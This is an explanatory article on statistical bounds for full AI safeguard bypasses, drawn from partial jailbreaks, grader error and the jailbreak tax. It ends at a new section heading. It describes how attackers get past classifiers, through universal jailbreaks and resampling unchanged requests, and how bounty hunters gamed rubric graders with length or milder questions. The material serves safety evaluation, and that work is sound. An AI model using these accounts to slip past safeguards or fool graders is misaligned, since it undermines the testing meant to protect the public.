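# Partial jailbreaks and near misses as evidence about the probability of a full safeguard bypass

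## What is a partial bypass, and what does a record with no full bypass already show?

Companies that build large AI models fit them with safeguards, measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as help with making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests safeguards, lists the usual ones in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026): training that teaches the model to refuse, filters on its inputs and outputs, and monitors that read its reasoning before it answers. Developers tend to combine several safeguards, each of which is called a layer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses classifiers (separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous exchanges) along with access controls, safety training and offline monitoring.

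Red-teaming means attacking a system to find out whether its safeguards hold. Developers do it themselves, hire outsiders, or offer bounties. A technique that gets past the safeguards is a jailbreak, and jailbreaks differ enormously in how useful they are to an attacker. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, whose team has tested models from most of the leading developers, distinguishes a one-off toxic output from a universal jailbreak, which can be reused to get accurate harmful information throughout a process that takes many exchanges with the model. Anthropic similarly cares about breadth because, where the harm depends on completing several steps, a broad technique is more likely to cover all of them. Testers therefore look for one strategy that gets detailed answers across a whole set of harmful questions.

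Testers often fail to find a full bypass of the best-defended models, but they seldom find nothing, and people disagree about what the partial results mean. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its model Claude Fable 5 under US government controls. According to the security firm F5, the company argued that a narrow, non-universal jailbreak of a kind found in every deployed model did not justify a recall. The Commerce Department lifted the controls after 18 days. By November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*). Such a rating ranks jailbreaks by severity but does not settle how much a mild one should change anyone's estimate of the chance of a severe one.

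### Full bypasses and four ways of falling short

A full bypass is the outcome whose probability we want to bound. It needs a definition before testing starts, because the obvious definitions differ. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Anthropic's classifier safeguards, cites an earlier definition of a universal jailbreak that requires answers to a majority of the target questions, but its main result concerns attacks that get answers to all eight of eight questions. FAR.AI requires answers to more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. An attack that gets answers to six of eight questions is universal under the majority rule, but it fails the all-eight rule and also FAR.AI's, since six of eight is exactly three quarters. The same test record therefore contains one full bypass or none, depending on the definition.

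A partial bypass is a measurable failure of a safeguard that falls short of a full bypass. There are four kinds, and one harmless example can illustrate them all. Suppose a restaurant chain runs an assistant that must never disclose the recipes for the chain's eight sauces. A full bypass would be a single method that gets a usable recipe for every sauce.

The attacker may get an incomplete answer, such as most of the ingredients of one sauce but no quantities or cooking times. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the grader. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) instructs its grader to consider, among other things, whether an answer makes significant progress even if it is incomplete.

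An attacker may get past some layers of safeguards but not all of them. For example, the model may write out the whole recipe, but a filter on the output stops the text before it reaches the attacker. The attacker sees a refusal and can't tell how close the attempt came. Only someone with access to the logs can count these partial bypasses, so outside testers will usually miss them.

The attacker may get some questions answered: complete recipes for three sauces, say, and refusals for the other five.

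A query may also work only on rare samples. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get different replies. If the assistant refuses a request 998 times in 1,000 and gives the recipe twice, the elicitation probability (the chance that this fixed query produces the forbidden output) is 0.002, and a tester who tries it once will almost certainly record a refusal. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows that such a refusal can mislead, since sending unchanged requests several times was enough to reach a 50% success rate, as judged by another language model.

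A partial bypass can combine these kinds. Cunningham and colleagues separately count attacks that get answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. This count measures both breadth and completeness.

### The zero-failure bound

Set the partial results aside for a moment. Testers make *n* attempts and none of them is a full bypass. Let *p* be the probability that any one attempt succeeds fully. If the attempts are independent and *p* is the same for each, the probability of a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls as *p* rises, so a large *p* makes the clean run hard to believe. The usual convention is to reject every *p* that would have given the clean run less than a 5% chance. The largest value that survives solves

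(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

For *n* = 1,000 attempts with no full bypass, the exact zero-failure bound at 95% confidence is 0.00299. This is about 0.003, or one full bypass in 333 attempts.

Medical researchers have long used this rule when nobody in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30. For any report of zero events, it also recommends checking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied, and for how long. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to AI. If a model produces no harmful outputs on 520 prompts, the size of one widely used test set, the upper limit on its rate of harmful outputs is 0.57%.

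Such a number is an upper limit, not an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that when drug regulators have companies assign frequencies by 3/*n*, some side effects that never appeared in trials can look more common than they are. The bound also does not mean that *p* lies below 0.003 with 95% probability, because that claim would require a prior belief about *p* from before the test.

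The bound is also less reassuring than it may look. If *p* were 0.003, an attacker who made another 1,000 attempts of the same sort would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, by the same arithmetic that gives the bound. A clean run also barely distinguishes one small probability from another. In Kaur's example, a clean run of 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely under a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 as under a rate of 1 in 2,000, which should barely change anyone's estimate. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials.

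Partial bypasses happen more often than full ones, so a record with no full bypass may still contain a dozen partial ones. Ignoring them would seem to discard useful evidence about how likely a full bypass is.

### Independent trials, drawn from the attacks that matter

The derivation assumes that trials are independent and alike, and red-team queries seldom are, because a skilled tester reads each reply and adjusts the next attempt. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes in this way has run one trial, so the unit to count is the campaign. Suppose that a record of 1,000 queries came from ten campaigns of a hundred queries each. Then *n* is 10, and the exact bound is 26%. (The shortcut 3/*n* is slightly too high when *n* is this small.) This 26% is a bound on the chance that a whole campaign succeeds, so it isn't directly comparable to the 0.3% bound for a single query. For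 an organization worried about determined attackers, the campaign figure is probably the relevant one.

Fixed lists of prompts have a milder form of the same problem. Writers generate the prompts in families from a few templates, and a model that refuses one member of a family tends to refuse the others. The standard correction divides *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of a family and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A thousand prompts then provide about as much information as 294 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.3% to roughly 1%. Kaur treats this correction as a first approximation and prefers a model that represents the dependence directly.

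When testers sample several responses to each prompt, they must also choose whether to count by prompt or by response. Anthropic's report on its older model Claude 2 gave four harmful cases among 328 prompts, but the testers had drawn five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Users receive individual responses, but Kaur can calculate an interval only for the rate per prompt (0.33% to 3.09%), because the report does not give the number of harmful responses.

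The probability of a full bypass may also change during an attack. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. If so, a thousand separate first attempts are weak evidence of how likely one persistent person is to succeed on the thousandth attempt.

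Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) come closer to the textbook conditions than most in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking. Their software assembled attacks at random from a fixed pool of parts, and they counted each assembled attack as one trial, scored over many harmful requests. None of 1,000 random attacks was universal against Claude Fable 5 or against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For each model, an upper bound of about 0.003 on the probability that an attack is universal is fair, but only for attacks drawn at random from this pool.

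That proviso matters because *p* depends on the method of attack as well as the safeguard. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap in Frontier AI Model* (2026) reports that the same team also ran 500 attacks against each model that experts had assembled from the same parts. On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the 1,000 random attacks (1.8%) were universal, compared with 231 of the 500 expert ones (46%). On xAI's Grok 4.5, the counts were 63 (6.3%) and 385 (77%). Each model's safeguards were the same in both tests, but the success rate was about 26 times as high on Gemini and 12 times as high on Grok because the experts chose their attacks with more care.

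The two models that held up also resisted all 500 expert attacks, which puts an upper bound of 0.6% on the success rate of such attacks. But Timm and colleagues left out every method that adapts to the target's replies, and FAR.AI itself calls the result "not a certificate of safety". Kaur argues that a zero on test attacks places no upper limit on the success rate of real ones unless some further assumption links the two. For example, bounty hunters found no attack that got every question answered by one of the classifier systems Cunningham and colleagues tested, but experts outside the bounty program later found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

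The probability *p* also depends on how a full bypass is defined, and it is larger under a stricter judge who counts borderline answers as failures. If a change of definition raises the count of full bypasses from zero to one, the upper limit on *p* rises from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

### Two meanings of "tighten" and "loosen"

Suppose 1,000 independent trials, drawn from the relevant attacks, produced ten partial bypasses and no full one. People who disagree about whether the ten partial bypasses tighten or loosen the bound on the probability of a full bypass are often answering different questions.

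One comparison is with the ungraded bound. An analyst who counts only full bypasses gets a limit of 0.003, and the comparison tests whether also using the grades gives a lower limit on the same record. A developer who says that testers "only ever got fragments" has this comparison in mind.

The other comparison applies the same method to a clean record, one with no partial or full bypasses. A critic who finds the partial bypasses alarming is asking whether the limit would have been lower if the same 1,000 trials had produced that clean record.

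Two records with no full bypass can give different upper limits on the rate of full bypasses, depending on how many partial bypasses they contain. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that every full bypass has to pass through a partial one, and that the completion probability (the chance that an attempt that reaches a partial bypass goes on to a full one) is known from other evidence to be at most one in ten. Ten partial bypasses in 1,000 trials give a 95% upper limit of about 1.7% on the rate of partial bypasses, and so about 0.17% on the rate of full ones. With no partial bypasses in 1,000 trials, the limits are about 0.3% and 0.03%.

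| Record of 1,000 trials | Limit on full bypass, grades ignored | Limit on full bypass, grades used |
|---|---|---|
| 10 partial, 0 full | 0.003 | 0.0017 |
| 0 partial, 0 full | 0.003 | 0.0003 |

The developer and the critic are both right about the same ten findings. The developer reads across the top row, where the limit falls from 0.003 to 0.0017, while the critic reads up the last column, where it rises from 0.0003 to 0.0017.

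The developer's argument depends on the assumed completion probability of one in ten. If that probability is one in two instead, the graded limit for ten partial bypasses becomes 0.0085, which is higher than the 0.003 limit calculated without the grades, so the developer's argument fails. The critic's argument still holds, because the limit would have been 0.0015 with no partial bypasses.

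## How are partial bypasses graded, and how far can the grades be trusted?

The example of ten partial bypasses in 1,000 trials assumed that the count was correct. In a real test, a grader has to read each response and decide whether the safeguard held, failed in part or failed completely. The grader is usually another language model, because having people read thousands of responses is too slow and expensive. If it misgrades even a few percent of them, the limits calculated from its counts can change severalfold.

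### Scoring an answer against a list

Anthropic grades red-teamers' responses in four steps, which *Constitutional Classifiers* set out in 2025 and *Constitutional Classifiers++* largely kept in January 2026. Researchers first collect answers to each harmful question from an unguarded model, one trained to be helpful but not to refuse. A language model then writes a rubric for that question, listing the key facts or steps that these answers usually contain. A grading model gives the red-teamer's response a point for each listed item it contains. Finally, the researchers compare this score with the average score of the unguarded model's answers.

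One response printed in *Constitutional Classifiers* earned six points out of twelve. Whether that counts as a pass depends on how the unguarded model scores on the same rubric. If its answers average ten points, the response reaches 60% of the standard, and if they average eight, it reaches 75%. A pass therefore means less when the unguarded model is weak in the subject, because half of a weak model's answer may be harmless even where half of a strong model's answer is dangerous.

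Cunningham and colleagues pass a response if it earns at least half the unguarded answer's score, and call it a "strong pass" if it earns at least three quarters. Anthropic's automated tests in 2025 used a lower threshold, a quarter of the topics in the unguarded answers, but also required at least two distinct harmful topics and a separate check that the response answered the question.

In the restaurant assistant example, the pass mark can determine whether an attack counts as a full bypass. Suppose the rubric for each sauce has twelve items, and an unguarded assistant gets ten of them on average. An attacker has one method that earns at least nine points for seven of the eight sauces and six points for the last one. If the pass mark is half the unguarded average, a recipe needs five points, so all eight sauces pass and the attack is a full bypass. If the mark is three quarters of that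 average, a recipe needs 7.5 points, so the last sauce fails and the same attack is only a partial bypass. If this was the best result in 1,000 trials, the upper limit on the probability of a full bypass is about 0.0047 with the lower mark and 0.003 with the higher one.

The results of Anthropic's 2025 bounty program also depended on how much detail an answer needed to count. Nine of the 113 reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions when the threshold was half the detail an unguarded model gives, but none contained answers to more than five when the threshold was full detail.

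The cutoff of half the items is a convention, and a count of items doesn't show whether the attacker has the ones that matter. A recipe loses one point whether it lacks the cooking time or the garnish. Attackers can also earn points without getting much help. *Constitutional Classifiers* found that the best reports in the bounty program mostly exploited the grading. Some responses picked up points through sheer length, and others answered a milder question than the one set. The researchers believe that many of these responses were much less useful than their scores suggested.

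The bounty also affected how far attackers went. It paid out once a response contained half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, so a red-teamer who got there had little reason to look for more. A score just above that threshold may therefore show where the attacker stopped rather than the most the safeguard would have allowed. The later program multiplied the reward by 1.05 for each additional strong pass, which gives attackers some reason to continue.

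### From refusals to graded scores

Most early papers on jailbreaks recorded only success or failure, and many counted any response that did not contain a refusal as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce one attack with a claimed success rate of 43% against GPT-4, and mostly got vacuous or incoherent text. They built a grader, StrongREJECT, that asks a language model whether the response refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. The model rates the last two qualities from 1 to 5, and the software rescales each rating to run from 0 to 1. The score is

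score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A response rated 4 for specificity and 3 for conviction has rescaled ratings of 0.75 and 0.5, and so a score of 0.625. A refusal scores zero, and so does a willing answer with the lowest rating on both qualities.

To check the StrongREJECT grader, Souly and colleagues had five people label 1,361 responses and took the median label. On a scale from 0 to 1, a simple search for refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.01. StrongREJECT's typical error on a single response was only 0.077 across the whole set, in large part because it recognized worthless answers. On the responses that people thought at least somewhat harmful, which are the ones that might count as partial bypasses, its typical error was 0.196.

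In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat a success rate as an estimate of a probability. Even with a better grader, someone must first define that probability by specifying what counts as success, which harmful goals matter and what the attacker is allowed to do. The grader only approximates the intended criterion, often poorly. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable probabilities and each measures its own probability accurately. Doctors would not compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, however large the trials were. Similarly, a partial-bypass rate with the threshold set at a quarter of the detail an unguarded model gives is not comparable with one set at half.

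*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* shows how much graders can disagree. A search for refusal phrases counted one attack as successful in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%), while a model following the StrongREJECT instructions counted 4 (2.7%). The researchers read 50 of the responses and found that 31 merely restated the request. The StrongREJECT-style grader was not always the stricter one, since it counted 56 successes for a different attack and a trained classifier counted none. The researchers had no independent labels for each response, so these gaps measure disagreement between graders and not the error of any one of them.

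### How often graders are wrong

A grader can also give different results when it receives an identical prompt twice. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested this in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a study of a stack of seven safeguards. They used the StrongREJECT rubric, set the grading model's randomness to zero, and compared 6,474 pairs of identical calls. The score differed in 17.6% of the pairs, and the label (breach or no breach) differed in 4.7%. Most changes in score did not cross the threshold for a breach, so an analysis of the scores includes noise that a count of breaches leaves out.

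Alotaibi and Ahmed dealt with this by grading each distinct response five times and taking the majority label. The grader also refused to grade 240 of 8,003 responses, mostly where the attack had succeeded, and a second model judged 167 of the 240 to be breaches. Recording each missing verdict as "no breach" would have understated the success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the safeguards.

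One of the two authors then labeled 618 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts. The author found 494 breaches, while the automated graders had found 402. The graders had missed 152 breaches and wrongly called 60 other responses breaches. The sample was deliberately weighted toward hard cases, so it can't give an error rate for the whole record. The grader's five votes had split on 341 of the responses, and it had declined to judge another 197. But even among the 80 responses where all five votes matched, the author agreed with the grader on only 63. Human labels are imperfect too. When the author later relabeled 124 responses, nine labels changed. Using the human labels in the main results raised the success rate by 0 to 6 percentage points, depending on the safeguard.

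The graders in this study found too few breaches, whereas Souly and colleagues found that most older graders gave too much credit. One reason for such differences is that breaches are more common in some samples than in others. When most responses are breaches, as in the sample of 618, missed breaches tend to outnumber false alarms because few responses are left to flag wrongly. The reverse tends to be true when breaches are rare.

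*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six graders against human labels. The best was JADES, which splits each question into weighted parts and scores them separately. On 330 responses that excluded refusals, JADES graded 3.9% of the failed jailbreaks as successes, and its other published scores imply that it missed about 8% of the real successes. At those rates, the two kinds of error cancel when about a third of the responses are real successes. The share is far lower against a well-defended model, so false successes would outnumber missed ones.

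Suppose a grader with these error rates reads the 1,000 trials that contain ten real partial bypasses. It would find about nine of them and wrongly flag about 39 (3.9%) of the other 990 responses. Fewer than one in five of the roughly 48 responses it flags would be real partial bypasses.

An analyst who counts all 48 as partial bypasses gets a 95% upper limit of about 6.1% on the rate of partial bypasses. Multiplying by the completion probability of one in ten assumed earlier gives a limit of 0.61% on full bypasses, compared with 0.17% from the correct count of ten and 0.3% from ignoring the grades. A good grader's errors are therefore enough to make the limit higher with the grades than without them.

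The grader's false positives also make the critic's comparison with a clean record less reliable. If none of the 1,000 trials had contained a partial bypass, the same grader would still have flagged about 39, give or take six. A count of 48 is not far outside that range, so it is hard to tell from the total whether there were ten real partial bypasses or none.

Grading errors may be less of a problem in real records than in this example. A filter's fixed refusal is easy to grade, and Mu's 330 responses were ambiguous by design. But on a broader set of 400 responses that did include refusals, JADES had a higher false-positive rate, 5.8%. Weaker graders do much worse. The grader from JailbreakBench, a widely used test set, agreed with people on 85.5% of the 330 responses, yet more than a third of the responses it marked as successes were failures. Mu's main results also merge partial successes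 with full ones, so they don't show how well any grader separates the two, which a graded bound requires.

A person can reread the 48 flagged responses in an afternoon and correct the false alarms, but the missed partial bypass is harder to find because it is somewhere among the other 952.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* warns that choosing the best of many responses can amplify a grader's false positives. If a grader wrongly passes 3.9% of failed responses and its errors are independent, it has a 98% chance of passing at least one of 100 failed responses to the same request. Errors on similar responses probably repeat, so the true figure should be lower. This concern applies directly to estimates of the elicitation probability, which require many samples of one query. The paper's 50% success rate for repeated, unchanged requests came from the StrongREJECT-style grader, while the search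 for refusal phrases gave a rate of 100%.

### Did the safeguard hold, or did the attack spoil the answer?

Even a correct grade does not show why an answer was partial. The safeguard may have blocked the missing part, or it may have failed completely while the attack made the model less able to answer any question. The second explanation is worse for the developer, because an attack that impairs the model less, or a more capable model, could produce the full answer without any further failure of the safeguard.

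Souly and colleagues found evidence that attacks reduce a model's ability. They ran 37 attacks on Dolphin, a model whose makers had removed its safety training. Dolphin would answer harmful questions without an attack, so any difference in its scores between attacks had to come from their effect on its ability. The attacks that were best at overcoming refusals in guarded models tended to produce the worst answers from Dolphin. The pattern was similar when the researchers gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions with the attacks applied.

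Later researchers named this loss the jailbreak tax. In 2025 Nikolić and colleagues found that it ranged from almost nothing to over 90%, depending on the attack. Cunningham and colleagues measured it on Claude Opus 4 with graduate-level science questions. The model got 74.2% right normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Guessing on these four-option questions would get 25% right, so the more damaging attack removed most of the model's advantage over chance.

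Such results suggest that an attacker who gets past the safeguards often gets poor help. Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that this protection shrinks as models improve. They applied 28 attacks to five Claude models on five sets of biology and other science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when allowed its maximum amount of reasoning. The attack that best evaded Anthropic's deployed classifiers still reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%.

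The tax affects which responses count as partial bypasses, because graders compare responses obtained under attack with unguarded answers obtained without an attack. If rubric scores fell in the same proportion as accuracy did, an answer that no safeguard had impeded would reach about 67% of the unguarded standard on Haiku 4.5 and 92% on Opus 4.6. If a full bypass required 75% of that standard, the Haiku answer would be graded as partial. Partial answers from older models could therefore be complete safeguard failures in which the attack method degraded the answer, and they would then be a poor guide to the completion probability on a newer model.

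Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on attacks meaningfully reducing a model's ability when they argue that the model is safe. Their evidence covers only one family of models and uses harmless multiple-choice questions as a proxy for harmful requests, and most of the 28 attacks do not defeat current classifiers. The researchers also took the best of ten ways of phrasing each question, so the results represent a skilled attacker better than a careless one. The tax also persists in some settings. It was larger on questions that need more reasoning, and in a preliminary test where an unguarded version of Opus 4.6 had to carry out a task on its own, a subset of the attacks reduced its performance by 40% on average. The preliminary test is relevant because a real attacker may want a whole project done rather than a few questions answered.

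Developers can separate the two explanations by running the same attack on an unguarded copy of the model. If, for example, the copy scores ten points on a rubric without the attack and the guarded model scores six with the attack, there are four missing points to explain. If the copy also drops to six under the attack, the attack accounts for all four. If the copy still scores ten, the safeguard accounts for them. Outside testers rarely have an unguarded copy, so the developer usually has to run this check.

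Anthropic made a comparison of this kind with a random tenth of the prompts from its 2025 bounty program. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that only about 16% of them got an answer with half the usual detail from a model with no safeguards, and 0.5% did with both classifiers running. The researchers think the first rate was low because red-teamers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers. The classifiers clearly stopped a great deal, but about five in six of the prompts would have failed without them. If 1,000 such prompts had produced no passing answer, only about 160 of them would have tested the safeguards. The upper limit on the success rate for prompts capable of working would then be about 3/160, or 1.9%, rather than the 0.3% calculated from all 1,000.

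## Do partial bypasses change the bound at all?

Suppose that people reread every response from the 1,000 trials and correct the grader's mistakes, and the corrected counts are ten partial bypasses and no full one. The ten partial bypasses alone do not change the upper limit on the probability of a full bypass, which stays at 0.003. They change it only if the analyst also knows or assumes something about how partial bypasses lead to full ones, and depending on what that is, the limit can go up or down.

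### The counts by themselves

Think of an attack as having two stages. An attempt reaches the partial stage with probability *q*, and an attempt that has got that far goes on to a full bypass with probability *r*, the completion probability. If every full bypass passes through the partial stage, the probability of a full bypass is *p* = *qr*. An attempt can then end in one of three ways:

- no bypass, with probability 1 − *q*;
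- a partial bypass that goes no further, with probability *q*(1 − *r*);
- a full bypass, with probability *qr*.

Now take a record of *n* attempts with *m* partial bypasses and no full one. The probability of such a record, for given values of *q* and *r*, is proportional to

(1 − *q*)^(*n* − *m*) × [*q*(1 − *r*)]^*m*.

Statisticians call this the likelihood. Many pairs of *q* and *r* give the same *p*. A *p* of 0.001 could mean that one attempt in a thousand reaches the partial stage and all of those complete, or that one in ten reaches it and 1% of those complete. For each value of *p*, the analyst picks the pair that makes the record most probable. The resulting curve is the profile likelihood.

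To find it, write *s* for *q*(1 − *r*), the probability of a partial bypass that goes no further. The likelihood becomes (1 − *p* − *s*)^(*n* − *m*) × *s*^*m*. For a fixed *p* it is highest when *s* = (*m*/*n*)(1 − *p*), and substituting that value gives

(1 − *p*)^*n* × (*m*/*n*)^*m* × (1 − *m*/*n*)^(*n* − *m*).

Only the first factor contains *p*, and it doesn't contain *m*. The curve therefore has the same shape whether there are zero, ten or five hundred partial bypasses, and an analyst who ignored the grades would get that shape too. The curve falls to 5% of its maximum height at the zero-failure bound, about 3/*n*.

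The algebra works because some value of *r* fits almost any record. Suppose *p* is 0.003. Ten partial bypasses in 1,000 attempts fit this best if *q* is about 0.013 and *r* about 0.23, so that we would expect thirteen attempts to reach the partial stage and three of them to complete. A record with no partial bypasses fits best if *q* is 0.003 and *r* is 1, which means the safeguard rarely fails, but fails completely whenever it does. In both cases we would expect three full bypasses, so seeing none is equally unlikely.

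The same thing can happen in a Bayesian analysis, which starts from a prior (a distribution of belief over the possible values) and updates it on the record to get a posterior. The standard prior for outcomes in several categories is the Dirichlet distribution, which gives each category a weight that works like a number of outcomes already seen. If all three weights start at 1, the record changes them to 1 + *n* − *m* for no bypass and 1 + *m* for a partial bypass, and leaves the weight for a full bypass at 1. The posterior mean for the probability of a full bypass is its weight divided by the total, or 1/(*n* + 3), which doesn't depend on *m*. The rest of the posterior for that probability doesn't depend on *m* either, whatever the starting weights.

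Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2002) found this result in a different setting in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems*. They considered an emergency shutdown system for an industrial plant, built from two separately written programs. Either program can shut the plant down, so the system fails only when both fail at once. A failure of one program corresponds to a partial bypass. With a Dirichlet prior, an analyst who counted single-program failures got exactly the same posterior for system failure as one who ignored them. Littlewood and his co-authors judged the prior useless for their purpose.

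Under a Dirichlet prior, the chance of a full bypass is independent of how the remaining outcomes divide between partial bypasses and none. An analyst who chooses this prior because it simplifies the calculation has already assumed that partial bypasses carry no information about full ones.

### Priors that connect the two stages

Other priors do connect them. Suppose an analyst considers every value of *q* from 0 to 1 equally plausible, does the same for *r*, and treats the two as independent. After the record, the mean of *q* is (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 2) and the mean of *r* is 1/(*m* + 2). The two remain independent, so the mean of *p* is their product:

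(*m* + 1) / ((*n* + 2)(*m* + 2)).

| Partial bypasses in 1,000 attempts | Mean of *q* | Mean of *r* | Mean of *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 | 0.50 | 0.00050 |
| 1 | 0.0020 | 0.33 | 0.00067 |
| 10 | 0.0110 | 0.083 | 0.00092 |
| 100 | 0.1008 | 0.0098 | 0.00099 |

Each partial bypass raises the estimate of *q*, because one more attempt got partway, and lowers the estimate of *r*, because that attempt went no further. The first effect is always slightly larger. Ten partial bypasses nearly double the estimate of *p*, but the next ninety add only 8%. The 95% upper limits follow the same pattern, rising from about 0.0018 with no partial bypasses to just under 0.0028 with ten.

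An analyst who skips the stages and starts by treating every value of *p* as equally plausible gets a mean of 0.00100 and an upper limit of 0.0030. Every row of the table is lower, but largely because of the prior, so the table is weaker support than it seems for the developer who says that testers only ever got fragments. The product of two numbers between 0 and 1 tends to be small, so before any testing, the analyst who uses two stages gave a 2.0% chance that *p* was below 0.003, while the analyst who skips them gave 0.3%.

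A fairer test keeps the two-stage prior and compares the estimates with and without the grades. Without them, the mean of *p* is 0.00086. The grades lower this estimate if there are five or fewer partial bypasses and raise it if there are more. Ten partial bypasses therefore count against the safeguard here, even by the developer's own comparison. The developer also can't promise before the test that grading will lower the estimate, because the graded estimates average exactly 0.00086 if the analyst weights each possible number of partial bypasses by its probability under the prior, given no full bypass.

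Reliability engineers have long known that analyzing a whole system and analyzing its parts can give different results. *Aggregation Error in Bayesian Analysis of Reliability Systems* calls this discrepancy almost inevitable and considers the analysis by parts more accurate, though resource-intensive. Philipson (2008), in *The "Bayesian Anomaly" and Its Practical Mitigation*, treated it as a fundamental logical problem and worked through its consequences for space launch vehicles. For bypasses, the analysis by parts deserves more trust only if the analyst has real evidence about the parts, and a uniform prior on *r* represents having none.

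Some industries do have such evidence. *Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation* (2013) estimates the frequency of rare accidents partly from precursors, the faults and near misses that form the first part of a known path to an accident. It demonstrates the method on the Deepwater Horizon disaster, where engineers could identify which failures had to come next.

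### Knowing one of the two probabilities

An analyst who knows an upper limit on *r* needs no prior. In the earlier example, capping *r*, the completion probability, at one in ten gave an upper limit on *p* of 0.0017 with ten partial bypasses and 0.0003 with none. This limit on *r* lowers the bound because *p* could be as high as 0.003 only if *r* were 0.23, which the limit rules out.

The more partial bypasses there are, the smaller *r* must be for the grades to help the developer. If *r* is at most 0.1, the grades stop giving a bound below 0.003 at about twenty partial bypasses. The last column of this table gives the break-even *r* for other counts.

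| Partial bypasses in 1,000 attempts | 95% upper limit on *q* | Largest *r* at which the grades still help |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0030 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.0047 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.0105 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.0169 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.0289 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.0629 | 0.05 |

The analyst should decide before the test whether to report the graded or the ungraded limit. Calculating both and publishing the lower one can push the chance of error above 5%. Splitting the 5% between the two limits prevents this but raises both of them, the ungraded one from 0.0030 to 0.0037.

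A useful limit on *r* has to come from outside this record, such as from new trials started from partial bypasses. In the record itself, ten attempts reached the partial stage and none completed, so with 95% confidence *r* is at most 0.26. Multiplying this by the limit on *q* gives 0.0044, which is worse than the 0.003 that the analyst had without any grades. The outside evidence also has to apply to the attackers who matter. A low completion probability among casual testers, most of whom give up after a fragment, is weak evidence about experts who would press on.

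Suppose instead that earlier tests have established that *q* is 0.01, but *r* is unknown, perhaps because the earlier testers stopped as soon as they earned their bounty. This time the testers continue after a partial bypass, and none of their 1,000 attempts is a full bypass. Each partial bypass is now a failed chance at a full one, so the limit on *p* falls as partial bypasses increase. It is 0.0045 with five partial bypasses, 0.0026 with ten and 0.0018 with fifteen. With none, the testers have learned nothing about *r*, and the limit is *q*, or 0.01.

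Partial bypasses therefore make a full bypass look more likely to an analyst who knows *r* and less likely to one who knows *q*. People may disagree about the same red-team report because they make different assumptions about which of the two is known.

Littlewood and colleagues found the same reversal in a numerical example for their shutdown system. They assumed that one channel failed on exactly 1 in 1,000 demands and the other on 1 in 2,000, and that 10,000 test demands produced no failure of the whole system. If the analyst ignored single-channel failures, the 95% upper limit on the probability of system failure was 0.000286. If the two channels had failed ten and five times, about as often as expected, the limit fell to 0.00018. If neither channel had failed, it rose to 0.000485, slightly above the analyst's limit of 0.000475 before any testing.

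That last figure seems absurd, because a perfect record has made the system look worse, but it follows from holding the channels' failure rates fixed. If each channel must fail a certain share of the time, then the more often the channels fail together, the fewer demands involve any failure, so a long run of demands without failures suggests that the channels tend to fail together. According to the paper, a run of 10,000 demands without a single channel failure would hardly ever happen at these rates. An analyst who saw one should question the assumed rates before concluding that the system is worse.

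The limit fell as far as 0.00018 because the prior was pessimistic, with about half of the better channel's failures expected to coincide with failures of the other. Littlewood and his co-authors took the improvement as a hint that the two channels tend to avoid failing together. But independent channels with those rates would both fail on only one demand in two million, so they would also be expected to have no joint failures in 10,000 demands.

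In another example, they left the channel rates uncertain and supposed that in 4,000 tests one channel failed alone 20 times, the other failed alone 15 times, and the two never failed together. The analyst who ignored the single failures got an upper limit of 0.0005, and the one who used them got 0.00067. Ignoring partial failures can therefore make a system look either worse or better than it is.

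### Counting a more frequent event

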